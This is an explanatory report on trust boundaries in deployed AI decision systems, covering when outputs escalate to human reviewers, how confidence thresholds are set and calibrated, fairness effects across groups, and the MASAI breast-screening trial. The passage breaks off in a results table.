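# Trust boundaries in deployed AI systems: when an output goes to a human reviewer instead of the end user

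## What a trust boundary is in a system that makes decisions

In an AI system that makes or prepares decisions, the trust boundary separates outputs that take effect without human review from outputs that a person must review first. An organisation sets this boundary whenever it lets software decide some cases and leaves the rest to staff.

Suppose a city's benefits office runs a chatbot. A woman asks when the office opens on Friday, and the chatbot tells her. She then asks whether her adult son, who has just moved back in, still qualifies for disability support. The chatbot drafts a ruling, which goes to a caseworker instead of to her. The caseworker reads the file, corrects a date and sends the answer the next morning. The woman is the end user, the person the system serves directly. Her son is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, who is often also the end user. The caseworker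 is the reviewer, and sending the draft to the caseworker is escalation, which the machine-learning literature calls deferral. If the chatbot scores each draft and escalates everything below 0.9, then 0.9 is the threshold. If it answers 800 of every 1,000 questions without a caseworker, its coverage is 80%.

The office, not the software, determines where the trust boundary goes. It could let the chatbot decide eligibility on its own, or have a caseworker check even answers about opening hours before the chatbot sends them.

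### A term from computer security

The term "trust boundary" comes from security engineering, where engineers diagram how data moves through a system to find its weak points. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an early article on the method, adds a dotted line for trust boundaries to the four standard diagram symbols, which represent data flows, data stores, processes, and the people or services at the system's edges. Microsoft's *Trust boundary*, a later page of instructions, gives firewalls, connections to third-party services and administrator-only areas as examples. A well-designed program checks anything from the less trusted side, such as text a stranger has typed into a web form, before acting on it.

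The Shostack + Friends Blog post *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* traces the term through textbooks. It is missing from the 2002 edition of Howard and LeBlanc's *Writing Secure Code*, but the 2003 edition includes and defines it. In 2004, Swiderski and Snyder wrote of "privilege boundaries". The reason for the word "trust" is less clear. The post describes the word as inherited without much thought, and mentions a link to the "trusted computing base", the functions on which everything else in a system depends.

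*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, applies the idea of a trust boundary to people who supervise AI. In security, privilege usually means the right to act inside a system, such as by writing data or running software. The paper also counts the right to intervene as privilege, so whoever can overrule a component ranks above it. Its diagram has five boundaries, including one between the users and the AI system and another between the AI system and its human overseers.

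In a decision system, a trust boundary still marks this change of authority, but it applies to individual outputs. A firewall separates parts of a network, and each part stays on its own side. The benefits chatbot is the same program whichever question it answers, so its boundary sorts each output by how much authority it has when it leaves the system.

Other writers use "trust boundary" differently. Within security alone, Laurens Sion and colleagues set out three meanings in a paper discussed on the Shostack + Friends Blog. In *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) used the term for the line between decision processes that people find trustworthy and those they don't. They wrote scenarios about setting a prison sentence or planning meals, varied seven factors with two versions each (128 combinations), and asked 320 online participants to rate two scenarios apiece. One factor was whether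 the AI decided alone or a person decided with its advice. That division is the trust boundary in this report's sense, but their study treated it as one of several influences on people's trust. The public may distrust a process with a reviewer at every step or trust one with no reviewer.

### Five design decisions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for organisations to record who oversees an AI system, what signals those people receive, what authority they have, how often they look and how they step in. The paper applies it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. For a trust boundary, there are five questions to answer: what triggers escalation, who receives the case, what that person sees, what they may do with it, and what happens to the end user in the meantime.

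Triggers are easy to write badly. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, point out that a rule like "complex cases go to a human" leaves complexity undefined. For a customer-service system, they propose instead to escalate when the system cannot reliably determine what type of need the customer has. This rule specifies both when the system should stop and what the reviewer should find out. In the benefits office, the rule might be to escalate when the file doesn't show who else lives in the household.

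The choice of recipient depends partly on skill, because a caseworker who knows housing rules may be no help with disability support. It also depends on who is accountable for the result. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight that several people share: an operator watches single outputs, a specialist takes borderline cases, developers follow the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer follows how the operators and developers communicate. But when Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for hiring, they found two officially appointed overseers, each of whom could assume that the other was responsible.

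The errors a reviewer can catch depend on what she is shown. A caseworker who sees only the chatbot's draft and an approve button can judge little beyond whether the draft reads well. To judge whether it is right, she also needs the case file, the rule the chatbot applied and the reason the case came to her. Gaube and colleagues note that she must still notice the relevant cue and interpret it correctly.

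The reviewer's authority also matters. She might be free to approve, edit or reject the draft, to ask the family for more documents, or to switch the chatbot off if she sees the same mistake ten times in a week. Gaube and colleagues warn about designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, lists the ways a human check can become ineffective: the person may see too little, come in too late, find checking too much work or lack the power to stop the system. Such review is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but cannot change outcomes.

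The end user's wait gets the least attention of the five, and Gaube and colleagues' template has no separate entry for it. Yet the office has to decide whether to tell the woman in the example nothing, promise her an answer by Friday, or give her a provisional ruling with a note that it may change. It also has to decide whether her son's payments continue while she waits, and what happens if no caseworker opens the case within, say, ten days. If the draft then goes out automatically, the office no longer requires approval and only gives its caseworkers ten days to object.

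### Review before release, after release and by sampling

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call required approval a "gate", meaning that the process yields no output without the person's contribution. They call a window for objections a "switch", meaning that the process runs by default but a person can stop or redirect it. They argue that the two differ in kind, although a long-used scale of automation places them on adjacent levels. If the caseworker is off sick, for example, nothing goes out under a gate, but everything goes out under a switch.

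Review before release doesn't have to be instant. Baum and Laux's test is whether a person can step in before the output takes effect, so an office that holds the day's rulings and reads them at five o'clock, before posting any, still passes. A supervisor who reads last week's rulings on Monday is reviewing after release. She can adjust the chatbot so that it rules better next week, and she can send the family a correction, but they may already have turned down a job or signed a lease because of the first answer.

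A gate isn't automatically the stronger protection, though. Building on Baum and Laux, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) holds that a person who routinely passes every output provides no oversight.

Their own study examined partial review after release. Eight tutors on a university statistics course spent three months checking conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, for a total of at least forty reviews a week. The logs carried no names, so a tutor who found a bad explanation could not follow up with the student who had received it. The lecturer wanted to judge the quality of the tutors' comments before letting them alter the assistant, and used them to update the model only once. The tutors found the work repetitive and remained unsure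 whether it made any difference. Eight people on a single course are thin evidence about reviewers in general, but the tutors' uncertainty follows from the design, because their comments could not change an answer a student had already read and they rarely saw them change a later one.

If 2% of the benefits chatbot's answers are wrong and a supervisor reads 50 at random each month, the chance that she sees no errors in a given month is about 36% (0.98 to the power of 50). For a fault that affects one answer in a thousand, the chance that she misses it is about 95%. A sample of this size will reveal a common fault within a few months, but it is a poor way to find a rare one, however serious, and it protects almost nobody whose case falls outside it.

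Many organisations mix these forms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's usual terms, in which a person is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and handling exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. It recommends combining them according to the stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. It also recommends checking a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the machine, to see whether they had really looked.

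### Why a warning to the end user is not review

An operator who doubts an output can send it to a caseworker, or send it to the end user with a warning that it may contain mistakes. The warning is easier because it reaches every user at once and creates no queue. In both cases a person reads the output before acting on it, but the end user and the caseworker are in very different positions.

The caseworker knows the eligibility rules and has the file open. The mother probably has neither advantage, which is why she came to the chatbot. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) argue more generally in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* that an organisation can use procedure and review to partly offset people's readiness to over-rely on a machine, whereas someone relying on an AI answer about a medication, a contract or a tax bill usually can't.

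American medical regulation distinguishes the two readers on similar grounds. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, software that advises health professionals can fall outside the rules for medical devices. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis of the advice. Software that advises patients or caregivers counts as a device, although the agency does not enforce the device rules against all of it.

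Even an expert reviewer needs time to check an output, and without it is not much better placed to do so than a patient. The FDA holds that software for urgent, critical decisions fails the independent-review condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the reasoning. For example, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from items like weight, smoking history and blood pressure, but it still oversees the same tool when it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

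It is doubtful whether warnings work at all. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI for tasks and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies it covered. In one study, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who did not see it. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence was limited. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers, suggests two reasons for the weak results: people may stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, or they may read it as a sign of candour and trust the system more.

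The last difference is responsibility. A warning is meant to shift the risk to the end user, but the law may not allow that. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

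The difference between an end user and a reviewer is less clear when the user is an expert. A radiologist with the scan in front of her, for example, can be both user and overseer. Expert reviewers can still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence that it is wrong.

### What can trigger escalation

A single system can combine several kinds of triggers for human review. Some depend on content, so every output of a certain type, such as a diagnosis, goes to a person regardless of the system's confidence. Others depend on legal effect, so a refusal of benefits needs a human decision but an award does not. A third kind depends on signs of danger, such as a user writing about suicide. In that case, the system brings in a person because of the user's state, even if the chatbot's reply is accurate.

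A model can also flag a case for review itself. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), a company paper, describes a model trained on labeled examples to answer YES, NO or TBD. A TBD can send the case to a reviewer or start a search for more evidence. The model chose the correct label for 82.6% of 44,597 test items and performed worst on TBD. Because TBD is also a prediction, the model can choose it when the correct label is YES or NO, or fail to choose it when it should.

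The remaining trigger is confidence, where the system escalates any output whose score falls below a threshold. Its results depend a good deal on where the score comes from, even though it looks like the most objective trigger. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke used eight reasonable set-ups, which differed in things like the wording of the instructions and whether the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but when Yorke referred every output scoring below 0.99 to a human, the rule flagged 0.9% of outputs under one set-up and 41.0% under another.

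An office that copied the 0.99 rule from one set-up to another could have nine cases in every thousand to review, or 410. This is partly because the score was the model's probability for a topic code at one chosen point in its output, and in set-ups where the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer. Escalating whenever the set-ups disagreed would not have solved the problem either. On 191 questions, about one in five of those on which all eight set-ups agreed, their shared label differed from the human coders' choice.

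## How a threshold for escalation is set, and the value judgements in it

An office that escalates every output scoring below 0.99 needs a reason for choosing 0.99 over 0.95 or 0.80. The usual reason comes from weighing the penalty for a wrong answer against the penalty for escalating. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer, which the field calls rejection. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard version of his rule, in which the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong answer, and c, a value in between, for a rejection. The system should reject whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c.

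*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2, where c is the penalty for declining to answer and a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and declines to answer in between. If c were above 0.5, the system would always answer, because the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time.

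Chow's c lumps together everything that follows a rejection. For an office with caseworkers it helps to split it up. Let e be the machine's chance of error on a case, C the cost of an error, R the cost of a review, and h the reviewer's own error rate on cases of that kind. Leaving the case to the machine costs e × C on average. Escalating it costs R for the caseworker's time plus h × C for the mistakes she will make. So the office should escalate when

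e × C > R + h × C

or, dividing by C, when e is greater than R/C + h.

Suppose a wrong ruling costs $1,000 and a review costs $20, so that R/C is 2%. If caseworkers get 4% of such cases wrong, the office should escalate anything with more than a 6% chance of error. If they get 10% wrong, the threshold is 12%. (A 6% chance of error is the same as 94% confidence, so a lower error threshold is a higher confidence threshold, and both send more cases to a person.)

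With these costs, the threshold depends more on the reviewer's error rate than on the cost of a review. Doubling the cost of a review to $40 moves the threshold by two percentage points, while replacing a caseworker who errs on 4% of cases with one who errs on 10% moves it by six. If the caseworker is no more accurate than the machine on some kind of case, the rule leaves those cases to the machine even when reviews are free.

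### Ten thousand cases

Suppose the office handles 10,000 cases in a year. The machine settles 8,500 of them and gets 1% wrong, which is 85 errors. The office escalates the other 1,500, which are harder. The machine would have got 25% of those wrong, or 375.

| | No reviewer | Reviewer errs on 10% | Reviewer errs on 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 8,500 automated cases | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Errors in the other 1,500 cases | 375 | 150 | 330 |
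| Total errors | 460 | 235 | 415 |
| Cost of errors and reviews | $460,000 | $265,000 | $445,000 |

For $30,000, the better reviewer prevents 225 errors, at about $133 each, and the worse one prevents 45, at about $667 each. A tired or rushed team could drift from the first figure toward the second. Above an error rate of 23%, the reviews would cost more than they saved. The escalation rate is 15% in all these cases, so an outsider who saw only that rate couldn't tell whether the reviews were effective or nearly useless.

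Sending the remaining 8,500 cases to a caseworker as well would cost $170,000. Even a caseworker who made no mistakes would prevent at most 85 errors, a benefit of $85,000, so on these figures the extra review would cost more than it is worth.

### Calibration

The rule depends on e, which nobody can observe. The office has only the model's score, which may or may not behave like a probability. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 95 of every hundred answers it scores at 95% turn out to be right. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers rarely check calibration for a whole population, let alone for separate groups within it.

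Poor calibration near the threshold is expensive. Suppose the office uses the 6% threshold, and the model's estimated chance of error on a batch of cases is 5% when the true rate is 15%. All of them go out without review, at an average cost of $150 each. Review would have reduced that to $60.

Hendrickx and colleagues warn that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the probabilities are estimated from data, as they are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when these estimates contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

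The score only has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. In the example with c = 0.2, a true probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96. An office can therefore focus its checks near the threshold. It can take a few hundred past cases that scored just above it, have an expert judge them afresh, and count the errors.

### The risk–coverage curve

Repeating that count at every possible threshold gives a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the cases the machine settles against coverage. In the 10,000-case office, 4.6% of the machine's rulings are wrong at 100% coverage, and 1% are wrong at 85% coverage. If the score were unrelated to whether a ruling was correct, escalating 15% of cases would leave the error rate at 4.6%.

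In selective prediction, the model answers only when its estimated chance of error is low enough. The curve shows the error rate at each level of coverage, which is the share of cases the model answers. An office can set an acceptable error rate and choose the largest coverage that meets it, or it can start from the number of reviews its staff can manage and accept the resulting error rate. Neither approach requires a value for C, but deciding that an error rate is acceptable involves an implicit judgement about C.

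*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, plots such curves for 16 AI agents. Each agent answered 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence as a percentage. The researchers used half of the questions to set thresholds, and on these OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But among the half or so of these answers in which each agent stated the most confidence, GPT-5.4 got 79.2% right and Sonnet 5 got 83.7%. To meet the same reliability target on the other half of the questions, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

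Across the 16 agents, accuracy was almost unrelated to how useful an agent's stated confidence was. Some agents stated their confidence too coarsely for the office to do much with it. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, for example, used only five distinct values, which leaves very few places to set a threshold.

### Learning to defer

A risk–coverage curve describes only the machine, but the escalation rule depends as much on the reviewer's error rate, h, as on the machine's, e, and h varies from case to case. Suppose the machine has a 15% chance of error both on housing questions and on questions about foreign pensions. Caseworkers get 5% of the housing questions wrong, so escalating one costs $70 on average, compared with $150 for using the machine's answer, and the office should escalate. They get 20% of the pension questions wrong, so escalating one costs $220 on average, and the office should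 not. A threshold on the machine's confidence can't separate the two kinds of question, because its confidence is the same for both.

Learning to defer trains the escalation rule on the errors of both the model and the reviewer. Its modern form dates from work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. CoDoC, the breast-screening system in the next section, applies the same idea. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, state the ideal rule, which is to hand over a case when the best available expert is more likely than the model to be right on that case.

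That version assumes no fee for consulting an expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds a fee for each consultation, so the loss from deferring is the expert's expected error plus the fee, which is again R + h × C. The system also decides which extra information to get for the expert, since a document that corrects one person's mistakes may not correct another's.

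The data is hard to get because, to learn where its caseworkers go wrong, the office needs their rulings on many cases whose right answers it already knows, including easy ones it would never normally send them. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce this work by consulting at most one expert on each training example. In the paper's experiments, the method matched the accuracy of ordinary training with fewer than 40% of the consultations. It doesn't help with turnover, because the office's estimates of h still describe experienced caseworkers after they leave.

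### Evidence before deployment

A threshold tends to perform better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore split their 750 cases in half, chose each agent's threshold on the first half, and tested it unchanged on the second. The target was 76% reliability across both the cases the agent settled and those sent to review. An agent qualified only if the lower end of its 95% confidence range was above the target. To allow for chance, the researchers aimed five points higher on the first half. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of thresholds passed with that margin, compared with 46% without it.

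Fifteen of the 16 agents qualified. The exception, GLM-5.2, had the lowest escalation rate, at 10.9%. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini-3.1-Pro qualified only by sending every case to a reviewer. A low escalation rate can therefore come from a capable agent or from errors that reach users unreviewed, and a high rate can come from caution or from a score that doesn't distinguish good answers from bad. Cho and Sun (2026) prove in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* that the share of work a system automates cannot establish that its output meets an organisation's standard.

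The READY results also depend on an assumption about reviewers. No one carried out the reviews, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers resolve 90% of escalated cases correctly. Since the agents never did better than 90% on the cases they kept, this assumption limits the reliability of every combination tested to 90%. The paper also reports how accurate reviewers must be for each result to hold. Sonnet 5 would still qualify with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna needs reviewers who are right 89.0% of the time, so it would fail if they were only slightly less accurate than assumed.

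Cho and Sun offer a statistical guarantee on the error rate among answers released without human review. Before deployment, experts check the pilot-task answers that each candidate threshold would release. The organisation approves a threshold only if the experts find so few errors that the result would be unlikely if the true error rate were above a set limit.

To rule out an error rate of 5% or more at a single threshold with 95% confidence, the office needs a sample of 59 answers, all correct. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of that happening would be just under 5% (0.95 to the power of 59). If one answer is wrong, the office needs a sample of 93. Testing many thresholds at once takes even more evidence, because one of them might pass by luck.

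Cho and Sun set an error limit of 5% in their test on questions about financial reports. As experts marked more answers, the share of work the system could release rose from 2.5% to 24.2%. About 1.2% of released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high scores from an automatic checker, either broke the limit or released no more than 1.3% of the work.

The guarantee covers the average over all released answers, not each kind of case. It also depends on the system and the mix of tasks staying as they were in the pilot, so the office has to collect its evidence again if the supplier updates the model.

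### When higher confidence does not mean fewer errors

All these methods need confidence and accuracy to rise together. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising a confidence threshold never makes the remaining answers less accurate if and only if there is no "inversion zone", a band of scores in which the system is more accurate than it is above the band. If the benefits chatbot were right on 97% of outputs scoring between 0.8 and 0.9, but on only 94% of those scoring higher, moving the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would send the more accurate group to caseworkers and lower the accuracy of the answers that still reach users.

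Whether accuracy rises steadily as more low-confidence outputs are withheld depends a good deal on where the uncertainty comes from. Doku found that it rose almost steadily when data were simply sparse, as with a new customer, but less reliably when the data changed over time. When a system learned from older film ratings and predicted newer ones, confidence based on the number of past ratings produced as many reversals as withholding answers at random. Signals based on disagreement among several models, or on the age of the data, produced fewer reversals but did not eliminate them. In a benefits office, the most common type of claim would have the most past data and the highest confidence scores, but the morning after a rule change, every ruling on it could be wrong.

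Unfamiliar cases cause a related failure. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a case sits between two answers, from novelty, where it resembles nothing in the training data. Many common models learn only the border between answers, so a novel case that lies far from that border can still get a high confidence score. Catching it takes a second check that measures how similar the case is to past ones.

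In a system that retries until an automatic checker approves an answer, a stricter threshold changes which attempt is released. Cho and Sun show that this can raise or lower the error rate among released answers.

### Whose losses go into C

Better data can improve the estimates of e and h, but data alone cannot determine C, because someone first has to decide whose losses it includes.

If the benefits office wrongly refuses the son's disability support, the office may lose only a few hours of a caseworker's time on the appeal, say $200, while the family may lose months of income. If the office counts only its own loss, C, the cost of a wrong refusal, is $200. With caseworkers who err on 4% of cases, the error threshold is then 14%. If the office also counts some of the family's loss and sets C at $1,000, the threshold falls to 6%. Cases with a chance of error between 6% and 14% therefore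 go to a reviewer under the higher value of C and straight to the claimant under the lower one, although the model, the staff and the claimants are the same.

Wrongly approving something and wrongly refusing it rarely do equal harm. In consumer credit, the example Sargeant and colleagues use, a wrong approval can cost the lender money and leave the borrower in debt, while a wrong refusal unfairly denies the applicant a loan. A lender that counted only its own losses from bad debts would review doubtful approvals carefully and let doubtful refusals through.

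An office that takes the opposite view might put the cost of a wrong award at $500 and a wrong refusal at $2,000. If it costs the caseworker's mistakes the same way, and she errs on 4% of cases, it should escalate draft awards above an 8% chance of error and draft refusals above 5%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method for when nobody can state these costs, which limits how many cases of each class the system may decline to classify. Somebody still has to choose those limits, and choosing them has the same effect as setting the costs.

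Wrong refusals are also harder to count. A lender learns which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Its estimate of e is therefore least reliable for wrong refusals, where the harm falls on the applicants.

Using an average for C is another choice, because it treats a hundred errors costing $100 each the same as one error costing $10,000, and many people would not regard them as equally bad. Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation set a separate cap on rare, severe failures, but the organisation must still decide which failures count as severe and how rare they must be.

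### Waiting, and the number of caseworkers

The rule so far includes the cost of the caseworker's time but not the applicant's. In the 10,000-case example, the machine would have been right about 1,125 of the 1,500 people whose cases the office escalated. They wait for a person to confirm an answer they could have had at once. If the wait costs each of them $50, the escalation side of the rule becomes $70 plus h × C, and the threshold for the better caseworkers rises from 6% to 11%. The higher threshold gives more people a quick answer but also results in more wrong answers. The $50 is an average, and a wait matters less to someone renewing a claim two months early than to someone whose rent is due on Friday.

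Staffing often determines the threshold before anyone does this arithmetic. Suppose the machine errs 35% of the time on 750 of the 1,500 hard cases and 15% of the time on the other 750, while caseworkers err on 10% of both groups. The rule says to review them all. An office with enough staff for only half will review the first 750 and let the machine decide the rest. Each unreviewed case costs $150 on average, instead of the $120 it would cost with a review, so the shortage loses $22,500 over the year. The office is acting as if a review cost at least $50, when it costs $20. How much weight claimants' losses get therefore depends on the staffing budget, and nobody has discussed what that weight should be.

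### Groups that a single threshold treats differently

Using one threshold for everybody can benefit some groups of cases more than others, even though it looks neutral. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They trained standard models on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text, then gradually raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five. But on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the worst group of sentence pairs rose from 65% to 75% as the share of cases the model answered fell from 100% to 50%, while accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. The gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

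On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photos and the groups combine hair colour with gender, the worst group's accuracy fell. That can happen when a model is often confidently wrong about a group. Suppose a model classifies 100 photos from such a group. It has low confidence on 60 and gets 40 of them right, and has high confidence on the other 40 and gets 16 right. With no threshold, its accuracy on the group is 56%. If the office escalates the 60 low-confidence cases, accuracy on the rest is 40%.

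Jones and colleagues trace the pattern to misleading cues in the training data. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to find fluid on X-rays may learn to look for tubes instead. It can then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed. If it misses them with high confidence, the system won't escalate their scans to a reviewer.

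As a remedy, researchers trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before applying any threshold. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for every group. This method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to, and they often don't.

Groups can also differ in how often they get an automatic answer. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, ran three image models on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. With the threshold set so that 80% of pictures overall got an automatic answer, the share in the worst-served group was 13 to 22 points lower. A different confidence score from the same models cut the gap to between 4 and 6 points but added 1.5 to 2.3 points to the overall error rate. On a second dataset, the same change of score raised the error rate in the worst-served setting by 5.4 to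 6.6 points, and for one of the models it didn't narrow the gap at all. An office therefore can't assume that a score that was fairer in someone else's tests will be fairer on its own cases.

Most of the groups in these experiments are defined by backgrounds, wordings or medical devices. The experiments establish how the effect arises, but they don't measure how large it would be for groups such as recent immigrants applying for benefits.

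Sargeant and colleagues examine how UK discrimination law applies to a lending system that withholds its prediction when its uncertainty is too high. A loan officer makes every decision, with or without a prediction. Applicants from under-represented groups often have thinner credit records, so the system is likely to withhold more predictions about them. These applicants would then wait longer and depend more on which loan officer they were assigned. The researchers argue that this can be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the same threshold applies to every group, unless the lender can justify it as a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. The lender would have to explain why it had not recalibrated the model, set thresholds by group, or shown the prediction to the loan officer with a warning flag. Sargeant and colleagues reason from hypothetical cases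 and concede that a flag might also prompt biased decisions.

Escalation can also narrow gaps between demographic groups if its designers aim for that. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier that can reject a prediction because it looks unfair or because it is uncertain. In a test on data about reoffending in Wisconsin, its developers counted every prediction that fitted a general pattern of discrimination as unfair. This reduced the differences in false-positive and false-negative rates between groups more than a narrower definition of unfairness did.

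An office has to decide whether equal treatment means equal coverage, where each group has the same chance of waiting for a person, or equal accuracy, where each group has the same chance of a wrong automatic ruling. If the machine is worse at one group's cases, lowering the error rate for that group will usually mean escalating more of its cases, so that group waits longer.

### The case for writing the costs down

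An office that sets an escalation threshold implicitly puts a price on a wrong ruling, whether or not it writes that price down. Suppose it escalates only cases with more than a 30% chance of error, each review costs $20, and caseworkers err on 4% of the cases they review. The office is then behaving as if a wrong ruling cost about $77 ($20 divided by 0.26, the difference between the two error rates). This is the best reply to a sceptic, who could say that the formula presents a political choice as arithmetic and that pricing a family's lost income at $1,000 is false precision. A claimants' group can also dispute a figure of $77 much more easily than a policy of sending uncertain cases to staff.

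The READY framework, by Chatrath and colleagues, stores measured results separately from the assumptions used to set the threshold, which include the reliability target, the reviewers' success rate and the cost of a review. Someone who thinks the target is too low can enter a higher one and recalculate the threshold without running the agents again.

This reply has less force against people who object to putting a price on certain losses at all. They may prefer a rule that sends every case of a given type to a human reviewer, regardless of the calculation. The reply also depends on the $77 being published, because claimants who never see the figure are no better able to challenge it than if nobody had calculated it.

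## Breast screening: dividing scans by risk score

About 2.1 million women a year attend breast screening in the UK, and fewer than 1% of their scans show signs of cancer, according to Zhang Jiawei's November 2026 report for the Xinhua news agency. Two radiologists still read every scan. European guidelines recommend this practice, called double reading, because a single reader misses more cancers.

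Each reader either clears the scan or asks to recall the woman for further tests. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look again and decide together. In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second reader knows what the first one concluded, while *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes two independent readings.

The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that it detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. If software could predict which scans were likely to benefit from a second reading, a programme could have the others read only once.

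### Who read what in the MASAI trial

Lång and colleagues tested this in a Swedish randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). A commercial program, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Readers could see the score. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, but readers were instructed to display the marks only after examining the scan themselves. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, and readers were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

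Every scan therefore had at least one human reader, so coverage, as this report defines it, was zero. The only step the software took without human approval was cancelling the second reading, so the boundary affected only how much review a scan got.

When the software failed to score a scan, two radiologists read it as before. That happened to 342 women, so the default mattered.

The scans with the highest risk scores get the most human attention because a high score is not a confident diagnosis. Lång and colleagues published the scores for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The last column below is based on a radiologist reading 50 scans an hour, the rate they assumed when estimating the time saved. It excludes consensus meetings.

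| AI score | Readers per scan | Scans | Cancers found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 102 hours |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | about 33 minutes |

The software would have been wrong for 13 in 14 women if it had recalled everyone who scored 10, and for one in 5,000 if it had cleared everyone who scored 7 or less. The second figure counts only cancers that a reader found. By the rule in the previous section, the second reader should review the scans that scored 10.

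Under the calibration, each score was meant to cover about a tenth of scans, but in the full trial only 7.2% scored 10. A programme that had planned its staffing around 10% would have had more radiologists than it needed, and if the share had risen above 10%, it would have had a backlog.

### More cancers from fewer readings

The trial enrolled 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022. The hospital's image archive assigned each woman at random to AI-supported or standard reading after her scan, and the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read. Only 0.2% of the women who came for screening opted out. After 80,000 women, the researchers could halt the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000, but the rate was 6.1 per 1,000.

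*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the screening results for all participants. The last row comes from the final analysis, published in *The Lancet* in 2026 and summarised in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
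| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
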